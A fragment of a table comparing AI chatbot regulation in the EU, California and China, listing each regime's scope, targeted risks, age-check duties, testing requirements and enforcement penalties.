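| EU: AI Act | General-purpose models, with the strictest duties for systemic risk | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | Not required | Adversarial testing required; code of practice names jailbreaks | European Commission; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
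| California: SB 243 | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content for known minors | Not required | Not specified | Private lawsuits; actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| China: rules of 2023 and 2026 | Public chatbots, with extra rules for human-like ones | Illegal content; virtual partners and relatives for minors | Companies must identify minors on human-like services | Standard sets refusal targets for fixed questions | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
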